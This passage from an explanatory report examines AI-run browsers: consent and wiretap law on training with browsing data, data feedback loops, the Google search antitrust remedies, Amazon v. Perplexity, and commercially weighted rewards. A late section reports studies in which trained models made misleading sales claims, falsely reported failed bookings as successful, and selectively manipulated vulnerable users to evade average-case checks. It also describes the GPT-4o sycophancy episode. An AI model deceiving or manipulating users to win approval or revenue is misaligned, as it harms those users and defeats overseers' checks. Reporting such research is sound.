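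A district judge ruled for Google in 2022. The judge reasoned that the general policy applied rather than the Chrome notice, because Google collected the data through its services on other websites, whatever browser people used. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed the decision, holding that the judge should have asked how a reasonable user would have understood the terms.

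Under this test, the company has to prove consent, and its disclosures must explicitly tell users about the practice in dispute. The court reads the disclosures as an ordinary user without technical or legal training would. If a general policy permits something that a more specific notice appears to rule out, a reasonable user may not have consented. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court without deciding whether Google had broken the law.

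The ruling helped users less than it might have, because in June 2025 the district judge refused to let the case continue as a class action, and few people would pay a lawyer to pursue such a claim alone. The judge's reason was that whether people had consented depended on what each of them knew.

*Rodriguez v. Google* went to trial as a class action. Everyone in the class had turned off a setting called Web & App Activity and could reasonably have expected this to stop Google from collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps, but Google kept collecting it. Google argued that it had disclosed this and that the data was not linked to people's identities. In September 2025 a jury in San Francisco found an invasion of privacy and awarded about $425 million to the class of some 98 million users. The jury rejected a claim under California's computer-access law, and Google said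 it would appeal.

#### Leaving the training setting on

If a shopper has ChatGPT's cloud browser buy shoes and never opens the settings, OpenAI would have a good argument that the shopper consented to training on the shop's pages. OpenAI discloses that it may train on users' content and that its data controls cover the websites used for a task. A reasonable person who read both statements would probably understand that the shop's pages could be used for training.

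Unlike in Europe, consent could still be valid if the setting was on from the start. The test also does not require the shopper to have read the terms. Courts generally hold people to the terms if the company displayed a clear notice and they did something to accept, such as clicking "I agree". The test is therefore based on a much more careful reader than the students who overlooked the clause about their first-born child.

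Consent is much less certain for pages the shopper only reads. OpenAI says that its Chrome extension stores browsing activity only when it becomes part of a task. Because this promise is specific, like the one in Google's Chrome notice, a broader sentence in OpenAI's general policy might not override it. OpenAI has made no such promise for the desktop app's built-in browser, but without an explicit disclosure it would struggle to prove that users had agreed to training on pages they read there.

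Neither Google nor Perplexity explains clearly which browsing data its training setting covers. A Gemini user might expect Google to keep a page's address but not the text of a medical letter on that page.

The *Rodriguez* verdict matters more for people who turn the training setting off. OpenAI discloses that a thumbs up can allow a conversation to be used for training despite an opt-out. This disclosure helps its case, but a jury could still decide that the setting appeared to offer more protection than it did.

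### Wiretap claims against AI assistants

California's wiretap law, written in 1967 for telephones, forbids outsiders from reading or listening to a communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved. Victims can claim $5,000 per violation, so a company can face a large liability even if it has few users. Federal law usually requires the consent of only one party.

Whether an AI company counts as an outsider to a conversation can depend on training. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued over a Google system that transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the companies' staff. Google argued that its system was a tool of the company receiving the call, like a tape recorder. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let the case proceed because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve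 its own AI models. Some other judges require evidence that a company actually used the communications for itself, which is harder to get than evidence that it could.

Two later lawsuits concern consent more directly. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, a man who had no account with the transcription service Otter alleged that it had recorded him in someone else's online meeting and used such recordings for training. In *Thele v. Google*, filed that November, the plaintiff alleged that Google had turned Gemini on by default for Gmail, Chat and Meet users.

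If a browser agent reads a message from a user's friend, the friend could bring a claim like the one against Otter, but the developer would have at least one strong defence, which is that the message was no longer in transit. This is true of an email that has been in an inbox for a week, and arguably of a web page that has finished loading. A live chat with a shop's staff would be a better basis for a wiretap claim.

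### Disclosed training without a sale

American law places the fewest limits on a developer that clearly announces it trains on its users' browsing data, honours its opt-out and sells none of the data. With no broken promise to act on, the FTC could try an unfairness claim, but it would need to show substantial injury, and the developer would respond that users could have avoided any injury by opting out. Under *Calhoun*, a clear announcement also makes consent easier to prove.

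California's privacy act has one broader limit. A company may use personal data only as reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose it collected the data for, or for another disclosed purpose compatible with the circumstances of collection. Regulators look partly at what people would expect. They could argue that someone who opens a bank statement in a browser does not expect to help train a chatbot, even if a privacy notice mentions training. No court appears to have applied this rule to training on browsing data.

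Washington State is stricter about health data. Under its My Health My Data Act, a company needs consent to collect health data for anything beyond providing the service a person requested, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The law also covers health information that a company infers from other data, and people can sue under it. If a shopper in Seattle asks an agent for shoes that won't hurt their bunions, the service they have requested is help with the shoes. The developer would probably need separate consent to train on that request in a form linked to the shopper.

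## Why owning the browser matters, and how it can lock in one channel

A company that runs its own browser can collect records that its competitors have to buy, generate or do without. If those records improve its agent, and the improvement attracts more users, the company's lead could grow with each new model. This cycle, known as a *data feedback loop*, may lead to *lock-in*, where leaving a product is so difficult or expensive that users or business partners stay even when they have a better offer.

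A data lead and user lock-in can occur separately. A company could have by far the most data while its users remain free to leave, or it could lock in users whose browsing records are useless for training.

### Testing the cycle

The cycle begins with more users producing more records, but it works only if users let the company train on those records. Someone who read pages in Atlas on the default settings did not give OpenAI that permission. Most browsing also doesn't involve an agent. Chrome is the most widely used browser in the world, but many of its users don't have access to auto browse. A much smaller browser could collect more agent trajectories than a large one if its users gave the agent tasks every day.

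The records then have to improve the agent. Cursor's training on live use brought gains of a few percent in coding, while Microsoft's small browser agents did well without any records from ordinary users.

There is less evidence that a better agent attracts more people, partly because users may not notice the difference. If one agent fails at 20% of errands and another at 13%, someone who tries ten errands with each can expect 2 failures from the first and 1.3 from the second. They could easily prefer the worse one by chance. People also use a browser for reasons unrelated to its agent, such as it being preinstalled on their phone.

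More users also bring in revenue, which the company can spend on paid demonstrations or on deals that distribute its product to more people. This could keep the cycle going even if users' records added little as training data.

### How much a lead in data is worth

A simple model shows what a lead in data might achieve. Suppose an agent's error rate falls with the number of useful sessions it has learned from:

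error rate = c × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of sessions, c is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly errors fall. If α is 0.1, a browser with 100 times as many sessions as its competitor has about 37% fewer errors, because 100^(−0.1) is about 0.63. If the smaller browser's agent fails at 20% of errands, the larger one's fails at 12.6%.

The exponent is an assumption, since no maker of an AI-run browser has published a measurement. For comparison, researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that the prediction loss of language models fell as a power of the amount of training text, with an exponent of about 0.095. But an agent can predict text slightly better without completing more errands, so the exponent for errands could be quite different.

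| Exponent α | Errors with 100 times the sessions | Sessions needed to halve errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21% fewer | About 1 million times as many |
| 0.1 | 37% fewer | About 1,000 times as many |
| 0.2 | 60% fewer | 32 times as many |
| 0.3 | 75% fewer | About 10 times as many |

When the exponent is low, the company that is behind loses little, but it can hardly catch up by collecting data. A high exponent makes the loss much larger and each extra batch of data more useful.

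The gap also narrows as both companies collect more data. With an exponent of 0.1, if both collect 1,000 times as many sessions, their error rates fall to about 10% and 6.3%. The larger browser still makes 37% fewer errors, but its lead shrinks from 7.4 percentage points to 3.7. More data also can't prevent some failures, such as when a shop has sold out. If these make up half of the smaller browser's original 20% failure rate, the larger browser fails at 16.3% of errands, only 18% fewer than the smaller one.

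Competitors can also use synthetic tasks as a substitute for users' records. Suppose the smaller browser has 1 million sessions, the larger one has 100 million, and each company generates another 50 million synthetic tasks. At the cost Microsoft reported for *Fara-7B*, each company would spend less than $50 million. If a synthetic task taught the agent as much as a real session, the larger browser's agent would make about 10% fewer errors than the smaller one's, compared with 37% fewer without the synthetic tasks. If a synthetic task taught a tenth as much, the larger browser's agent would make about 25% fewer errors.

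For a clinic's patient portal, perhaps neither company has a good substitute, in which case the full advantage would remain. A large browser's lead could therefore be small for shopping on popular websites but considerable for errands on obscure websites that require signing in.

### The precedent in web search

A feedback loop of this kind has already operated in web search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the exclusive default search engine. The payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). About half of U.S. searches went through these paid defaults. Another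 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default.

A search engine records which results people click, how long they spend on the results page and whether they return to it after following a link. If most people who search for "wide running shoes" skip the first result and choose the third, the engine can move the third one up. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google used this data at every stage of search, including deciding which pages to collect and how to rank them. NavBoost, one of its main ranking models, ran on 13 months of clicks and queries. Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than 17.5 years to collect as much.

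Google's data was also far more varied. The court cited an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over seven days. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Rare queries made up about a third of Google's searches but 90% of its distinct queries, and they were among the queries that smaller search engines handled worst. This is the closest parallel to browser agents, because a popular browser may load a small council's booking page hundreds of times a month while a competitor's users never open it.

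The case also provides some evidence of diminishing returns to data, since the court found that even a small amount can noticeably improve a search engine that has little. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries without outside help, but it had more trouble getting users. It closed within four years of launching, partly because it had no efficient way to reach people.

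#### What Google did with Chrome's data

Chrome contributed to Google's lead mainly by sending searches to Google. There is much less evidence about Google's use of Chrome browsing records. Two trial exhibits suggested that Google calculated a page's popularity partly from Chrome visits. One was notes that the U.S. Department of Justice published as *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

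The court quoted a line from the notes that the popularity signal "uses Chrome data". But the government offered no testimony about the signal, so the judge could not tell how far it depended on users' data and did not order Google to share it. The exhibits are evidence that a browser's owner used browsing data to improve another product, but not that the owner gained a large advantage from doing so.

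Search data is also easier to learn from than an agent's records. Someone who clicks the third result has chosen it from a list of alternatives, and other users face the same choice. An agent trajectory usually contains one attempt, and the user's reaction may be hard to interpret. A new browser agent also starts from a general model that can already read unfamiliar pages. According to the notes of the call, Google's engineers had built almost all of its ranking signals by hand and looked at data to set the thresholds. A competitor with little data would probably find it easier to build a usable agent than a usable search engine.

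### The bids for Chrome, and the remedies

The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, and AI developers expressed interest in buying it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI would want to buy Chrome if the court forced a sale. In August 2025 Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for it, far more than Perplexity's own valuation at the time, although Google had not put Chrome up for sale. Forrester's *Don't Call It A Browser War* calls the offer facetious. OpenAI's interest is better evidence of what an established browser is worth to an AI developer, because OpenAI built its own browser within months but could not create a user base like Chrome's.

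On 2 September 2025 the judge refused to order Google to sell Chrome. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had not found that Google broke the law by owning Chrome or by making itself the default there, and the judge considered the link between Google's illegal contracts and its dominance too weak to justify breaking up the company. Chrome also relies on Google's systems for sign-in, storage and security, and more than 80% of its users live outside the United States. The government's own economist estimated that a sale would shift only about 7% of the search market to competitors.

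The court imposed milder remedies, which last six years:

- Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It can still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change the default every year.
- Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some data about the pages in its search index, as well as certain data about how users search.
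- It must supply those competitors with search results and text adverts for up to five years while they build their own systems.

AI companies can qualify if they plan to compete in search. Turley testified that slightly more than half of what people want to do in ChatGPT relies on rare queries, and that the index data would help OpenAI build a better product faster.

The judge limited the index data to basic facts, such as a page's address, when Google last collected the page and whether it looks like spam. Google does not have to share its measures of popularity and quality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that such limits can make a good remedy ineffective. It also notes that Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as the next largest.

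A more basic limitation of the remedies for browser agents is that the datasets come from Google Search and do not include Gemini's trajectories in Chrome. A competitor could use them to find more shoe shops, for example, but not to learn how to check out on their sites. The judge also declined to require screens that let people choose a search engine or to stop Google from favouring its own products, so Google can keep Gemini as Chrome's built-in assistant.

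#### The appeal

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the entire judgment, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. In January 2026, it also asked Judge Mehta to suspend the data-sharing and search-results duties during the appeal (MediaPost, *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*).

Google argues that it won its customers by competing on the merits, and that any company that wins customers leaves its competitors with less data. The U.S. Department of Justice responds that Google's contracts kept competitors out of the most important channel for years, so they never had a fair chance to collect the data. A dispute about an AI-run browser would probably also depend on how the browser gained its users. Its lead in data would be much harder to challenge if people chose the browser because its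 agent was better than if its owner had paid to exclude other agents.

The government has not appealed the decision on Chrome. It is asking instead for a ban on Google's payments to distributors, and warns that Google could otherwise use its monopoly profits to suppress competition from AI products. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The court had not scheduled a hearing by 21 October, when the government filed its final brief. The two sides also disagree in the lower court about how to carry out the remedies, where Google says the government's proposals go beyond the judge's order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

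### The duty to share search data in Europe

In the European Union, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer other search engines anonymised data about queries, clicks, views and rankings, even without a finding that it broke competition law. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, hardly anyone took up Google's first offer. Google had excluded AI chatbots and removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, which were the queries competitors most needed.

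On 16 July 2026 the Commission decided that AI chatbots with search functions qualify. A company must have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It must also have at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU and pass an independent audit. Perplexity is an obvious candidate. A new browser with a few thousand European users would not qualify.

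Google must remove usernames, exact times and queries that contain rare terms such as street addresses. Each user whose data it shares must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. These rules protect people but also remove some of the rare queries that smaller search engines struggle with. Companies can receive the data for up to five years, at a price that mainly covers Google's cost of supplying it. Google has until January 2027 to finish its price offer.

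AI developers may use the data to improve a chatbot's search, for example by interpreting misspelled queries correctly, but they are not allowed to train general-purpose models on it. The decision should therefore help an assistant find a page, but it won't provide examples of how to complete a task on that page.

A companion decision on Android deals more directly with access to users. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance*, people will be able to use their voice to open another company's assistant and have it act in their apps. If this works well, a competitor could collect its own trajectories on Android phones.

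### What makes leaving costly

Many people keep using a product they never chose because it is the default. Judge Mehta found that people rarely change their default search engine, and that many don't know they have one. Gemini has a similar advantage in Chrome because it is built in. To use another company's assistant, people have to find and install an extension or switch browsers.

Saved memories and sign-ins become more valuable the longer someone uses a browser. An assistant may have learned that a shopper has wide feet and prefers two shops, while a new one would have to ask or guess. OpenAI warned departing Atlas users that they could not import cookies or active sessions into another browser, so they would have to sign in to each website again. For most people this is an inconvenience, but someone whose agent works across 30 business accounts might put off switching for months.

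Browsing history is often easier to bring into a product than to take out. When Atlas launched, OpenAI invited new users to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and history from their old browser. Nine months later, OpenAI gave users about 30 days' notice that Atlas would close and advised them to save any pages they might need, because their history would not transfer.

Lock-in can affect businesses too. A shop that builds site tools for OpenAI's agent may not want to pay to rebuild them for another company's agent, so its customers would find that OpenAI's agent works better there. A common technical standard would reduce this problem.

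### Working inside someone else's browser

A developer without a successful browser can offer an extension for Chrome, but it must accept Google's rules. As of 2025, extensions in the Chrome Web Store could collect only the browsing activity they needed for a user-facing feature that the store page prominently described. The developer could use the data to provide or improve the extension's single purpose, but could not sell it or use it for personalised advertising.

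Training a browsing agent on the tasks it performs might count as improving the extension. Collecting complete browsing histories to train a general chatbot would be much harder to justify. OpenAI's promise not to keep a separate complete record of what people do in Chrome is consistent with these rules, though OpenAI does not present it as a response to them.

The store's rules don't apply to Gemini in Chrome, which is part of the browser and covered by Google's broader terms. So if the shopper looks at the same pair of shoes with Gemini and with a competitor's extension, Google has more freedom than the competitor to reuse the record. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Vekaria and colleagues found extensions that collected much more than their makers had disclosed.

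Google also controls what extensions are technically able to do. In 2024 and 2025 it phased out an older extension system, which stopped the original version of the ad blocker uBlock Origin from working in Chrome. Google cited security and privacy as its reasons. A similar change to the functions that AI extensions use to click and type could disable another company's agent, even if Google had a sound security reason for it.

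Building a separate browser reduces this dependence but does not end it. Comet and Atlas both used Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and Google does most of the work on Chromium. Other companies can copy and change the code, but they would have to maintain any part they stopped taking from Google.

#### What Atlas's retirement suggests

OpenAI said it was closing Atlas to consolidate ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one desktop app. James Sun of OpenAI said the new browsing features drew on lessons from people who "took a leap of faith on a new browser" (The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026). In April, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser had already said the company would stop pursuing side projects (TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, 2026). The Next Web interprets the closure as a bet that people will spend their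 time in the assistant rather than the browser.

Atlas's retirement is evidence against a strong version of the feedback loop. If records from a separate browser had been giving OpenAI a growing lead, it would have had good reason to keep Atlas. But OpenAI can still collect agent trajectories through Atlas's successors. It mostly gave up the chance to observe ordinary browsing, which is less useful for training an agent.

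It also gave up some independence. The app's built-in browser has tabs, a password manager and support for extensions, but 9to5Mac notes that the app doesn't put browsing first. When OpenAI's agent works through the Chrome extension instead, it runs in a browser owned by one of OpenAI's main competitors, whose own assistant is easy to open there. Despite ChatGPT's popularity, OpenAI apparently found it easier to work within Chrome than to persuade people to leave it.

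### Amazon v. Perplexity

A browser's owner can collect agent trajectories only from websites where the agent can work, and some website owners don't want it there. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to identify its assistant with a *user-agent string*, a line of text that tells a website which program is visiting. The string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon says that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause AI shopping but later resumed it, disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

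Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, both written to stop hacking. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's website. The judge considered Amazon likely to win because Perplexity lacked Amazon's permission, even if customers had given theirs.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the decision depended on how Comet works. Perplexity's servers issue the instructions, but only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help, and that Perplexity probably had not. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the claim that the assistant might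 not choose the best product or price.

This reasoning gives a legal advantage to companies whose agents work in a browser on the user's device. The court suggested that the result might be different if the agent had more autonomy or the AI company's servers communicated directly with the website. OpenAI's cloud browser loads pages on OpenAI's computers, so a website would have a better argument against it. The developer of a Chrome extension that works through the user's computer could rely on the same Ninth Circuit reasoning as Comet's developer, without owning the browser.

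The case is not over, because the ruling concerned only a preliminary ban and the court sent the dispute back to the district judge. Amazon said in August that it remained confident and was considering its next steps. Websites can still sue for breach of their terms of service and try to detect and block agents. If large shops succeeded, every browser would lose some of its best training data. If they instead made deals with one or two agents, the companies behind those agents could gain a lead that competitors couldn't close with synthetic data from public pages.

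### How strong the lock-in is likely to be

Switching browsers is generally easy. Most browsers are free, take a few minutes to install and can import bookmarks and passwords. People can also use two, perhaps Chrome for reading and Comet for errands. Companies were still launching new AI browsers in the second half of 2026, and investors would be unlikely to fund them if they thought the market was closed to newcomers.

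However, changing a default search engine is even easier, and hardly anyone did it. The better argument against lock-in is that people change their habits for a product that is different enough. Judge Mehta noted that tens of millions of people were using chatbots such as ChatGPT to find information they would previously have looked up on a search engine. They did so even though Google was the default on most of their devices. A slightly better browsing agent probably wouldn't persuade many people to switch, but one that could reliably handle their insurance claims might.

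Diminishing returns to data also help newcomers. In the model above, a competitor with a hundredth of the leader's data still has a usable agent, and it can buy or generate more examples. A newcomer might do best to specialise. A browser for recruiters, for example, could collect more records of recruitment websites than Chrome does, despite having far fewer users.

Browsers can also let people switch AI models without switching browsers. In Firefox's Smart Window, the shopper can choose among models or connect one that Mozilla doesn't offer, while keeping the same bookmarks, history and sign-ins. Mozilla does not train on the shopper's interactions, so it gains no data advantage from them. Because the shopper can switch models at any time, model developers would have to compete for each errand if most browsers worked this way.

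But Firefox, one of the main browsers that let people choose their AI model, has few users compared with Chrome and depends on money from Google, which owns Chrome and Gemini. Google pays Mozilla and other companies for default placement in search. Judge Mehta refused to ban those payments partly because losing them could cripple some of the recipients.

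## Whether the loop steers models toward the platform's commercial aims

Google pays to be the default search engine because searches bring it advertising revenue. A company that runs a browser agent has more ways to earn money, since the agent can also choose the shop and the product. If the company trains the agent on records of past errands, the agent could learn to favour shops and products that earn the company money. For example, it might choose shoes that fit a shopper with wide feet a little worse, even if nobody at the company intended it.

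### How the companies make money

The browser's owner may earn money from advertisers for clicks, from shops as commissions on sales, and from shoppers through subscriptions. Companies may also value the time people spend in a product, because it lets them show more ads and makes using the product a habit.

These sources of income reward different behaviour. Subscribers who get the wrong shoes may cancel, so subscriptions give the company a reason to find the right ones. Commissions give it a reason to prefer shops that pay them. If the company wants people to spend more time in its browser, it benefits when a shopper keeps comparing shoes after finding a good pair.

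Perplexity was unusually open about its interest in browsing data. In April 2025, before the company released its Comet browser, chief executive Aravind Srinivas told the podcast TBPN that "we want to get data even outside the app to better understand you" (Stuff, 2025). He planned to use the data to build better profiles of users and perhaps show them ads in Perplexity's Discover feed. Requests typed into an AI assistant were not enough because some are purely about work, according to The Keyword's *Perplexity’s ‘Comet’ browser will track users’ data to sell “hyper-personalized” ads*. Srinivas later clarified that users could opt out, according to Nerdschalk's *Perplexity’s New Browser ‘Comet’ to Track All Online Activity for Hyper-Personalized Ads*.

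Perplexity seems to have changed direction since then. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was phasing out ads because they could make people distrust its answers. It does let people buy products directly in its assistant, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a comparison of the main assistants. Its October 2026 terms still allow it to record the browsing history of users who link an account to Comet. But Srinivas was describing a way to choose ads for a particular person, which takes a profile of that person and doesn't require training a model on anyone's records.

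#### Ads in ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, people on the Free and Go plans may see ads unless OpenAI identifies them as under 18. The ads are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI matches them to the current chat and, if personalisation is on, to past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. It keeps ads away from chats about health or politics and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks. It promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and says, "We don't optimize for time spent."

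OpenAI currently shows ads only to ChatGPT users on the Free and Go plans, who cannot use the cloud browser, so the people whose tasks the browser records do not see ads. This weakens OpenAI's immediate reason to steer the agent toward advertisers, though the company could change who sees ads or who can use the browser at any time.

OpenAI's advertising business is growing quickly. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026), OpenAI put its ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and described advertising as one pillar of its business, alongside subscriptions. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so this was less than a dollar per user a year. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Since May, advertisers have also been able to bid for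 clicks, so OpenAI can earn more when people click.

OpenAI has also tried commissions. When it launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, shops paid a fee on each purchase users completed inside ChatGPT. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. In March 2026 OpenAI moved away from the feature and let shops use their own checkouts.

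In early December 2026, Google was preparing to bring ads to the Gemini app but had not yet done so. Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to develop them, as Horne reported in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (2026). The job listing described using several messages from a chat to match people with ads. This is evidence of a plan, but it doesn't establish what data Google will use.

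Google already shows ads in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine. In October it announced that it would extend them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, 2026). That month it also changed its privacy policy to let information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive shape these ads (Osmundson, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, promises to keep Claude free of ads and paid product placements.

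### A reward that counts revenue

The most direct way to steer an agent through training is to include revenue in the reward for reinforcement learning:

reward = value to the user + w × commission

The weight w determines how much the company's income counts. Suppose one pair of shoes is worth 10 to the shopper and earns the company a commission of 1, while another is worth 8 and earns a commission of 3.

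| w | Reward for the better pair | Reward for the higher-paying pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |

Once w exceeds 1, training favours the pair that is worse for the shopper. This threshold is the difference in value divided by the difference in commission, here 2 ÷ 2. If the two pairs were worth 10 and 9.9, the threshold would be 0.05. A small commercial weight would therefore mostly affect choices between similar products, where each shopper loses little and probably won't notice.

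The developer also has to estimate the value to the user, usually from behaviour. If few people return shoes that are merely uncomfortable, the estimate might capture only a quarter of the real difference between the pairs. The measured difference would then be 0.5 instead of 2, and any weight above 0.25 would make the agent choose the worse pair.

Revenue can affect the reward even if the developer never includes commissions in the formula. If the reward counts completed purchases, an agent gets the full reward for persuading a shopper to settle for a mediocre product and nothing for correctly reporting that no shop has a suitable one.

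No maker of an AI-run browser appears to have disclosed using a reward based on revenue or time spent. But researchers have trained models on similar rewards to see how the models' behaviour changes.

#### Training models to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. For the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities who chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the pitches most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

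El and Zou tested the models on another 1,024 products and had GPT-4o check the pitches against the product descriptions. They ran similar experiments with campaign statements for voters and with social media posts about the news. The table gives the results for the second version of the method. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
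|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Misleading claims usually became more common after training, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

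The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's summary was an increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or only about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by a larger proportion even though it barely sold more, which makes it hard to argue that the deception produced the sales. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled for Qwen but fell for Llama. The simulated customers never received the product, so unlike real customers, they couldn't return it if a claim turned out to be false.

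#### Training models on approval

In an earlier experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small models to win approval from simulated users rather than to make sales. One model, a booking assistant, learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

In another test, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so a check of its average behaviour could have missed the problem. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others. The models are now old and the users were simulated, but a browser agent would have more information about its users than these models had, because a person's browsing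 history may reveal impulsive purchases or money problems.

Feedback from real users caused a related problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The following week, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

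OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the problem. The small group of users who tried the update before its general release seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave those results more weight than some expert testers' sense that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The episode is good evidence that rewards from ordinary use can push a widely used model in a direction its developer does not want. But the feedback consisted of ratings, not browsing records, and OpenAI reported no attempt to increase revenue.

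### Records that already favour the platform

Even without a commercial reward, an agent could learn a commercial preference from the records. Shops and search engines decide which results people see first, and people tend to click on those. If sponsored shoes are at the top of the page, the records will contain many clicks on sponsored shoes. A model trained by behaviour cloning will copy those clicks whether people made them because they liked the shoes or because the shoes came first.

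A browser's defaults can have the same effect. Many Chrome users begin a task with a Google search because Google is the default. A model trained on their browsing histories might learn to start with Google even for someone who would do better with another search engine.

The preference could grow if the agent's own choices enter the next set of training data. Suppose the agent chooses a sponsored product in 10% of purchases, which means odds of 1 to 9, and each retraining multiplies the odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22:

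odds after n rounds = (1/9) × e^(0.2 × n)

The share of sponsored choices rises to about 12% after one round, 23% after five and 45% after ten. A company that compared each version only with the previous one would see increases of two to five percentage points, and might not realise how much the share had risen since the start.

The factor of 1.22 is an assumption, because no company has published a measurement. The effect could level off or disappear, for example if shoppers often reject the sponsored products and the developer trains on their corrections.

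#### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which such a cycle settles down. Their paper *Performative Prediction* (2020) deals with models that change the data they are trying to predict. A traffic forecast does this when drivers avoid the road it expects to be busy. If D(θ) is the data that results from using a model with settings θ, each retraining does the following:

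next θ = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

The model has reached a *stable point* when retraining leaves its settings unchanged.

Suppose 10% of shoppers would choose sponsored shoes without an agent. Once the agent is in use, the sponsored share in the records is that 10% plus half the share the agent recommended in the previous round. If the agent starts at 10% and imitates the records each time, its share rises to 15%, then 17.5%, and eventually settles at 20%. It would then pass a test of its accuracy on the latest records, even though it recommends sponsored shoes twice as often as shoppers would have chosen them on their own.

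Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data does not react too strongly to the model. The condition is

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how much the data shifts when the model's settings change, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the shoe example, the distance halves each time.

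The proof also requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which large neural networks don't have, so it can't establish whether a browsing agent would stabilize or keep drifting. A stable point also isn't necessarily a good result, since other settings might have a lower loss once the data had adjusted to them.

#### Hidden incentives to change users

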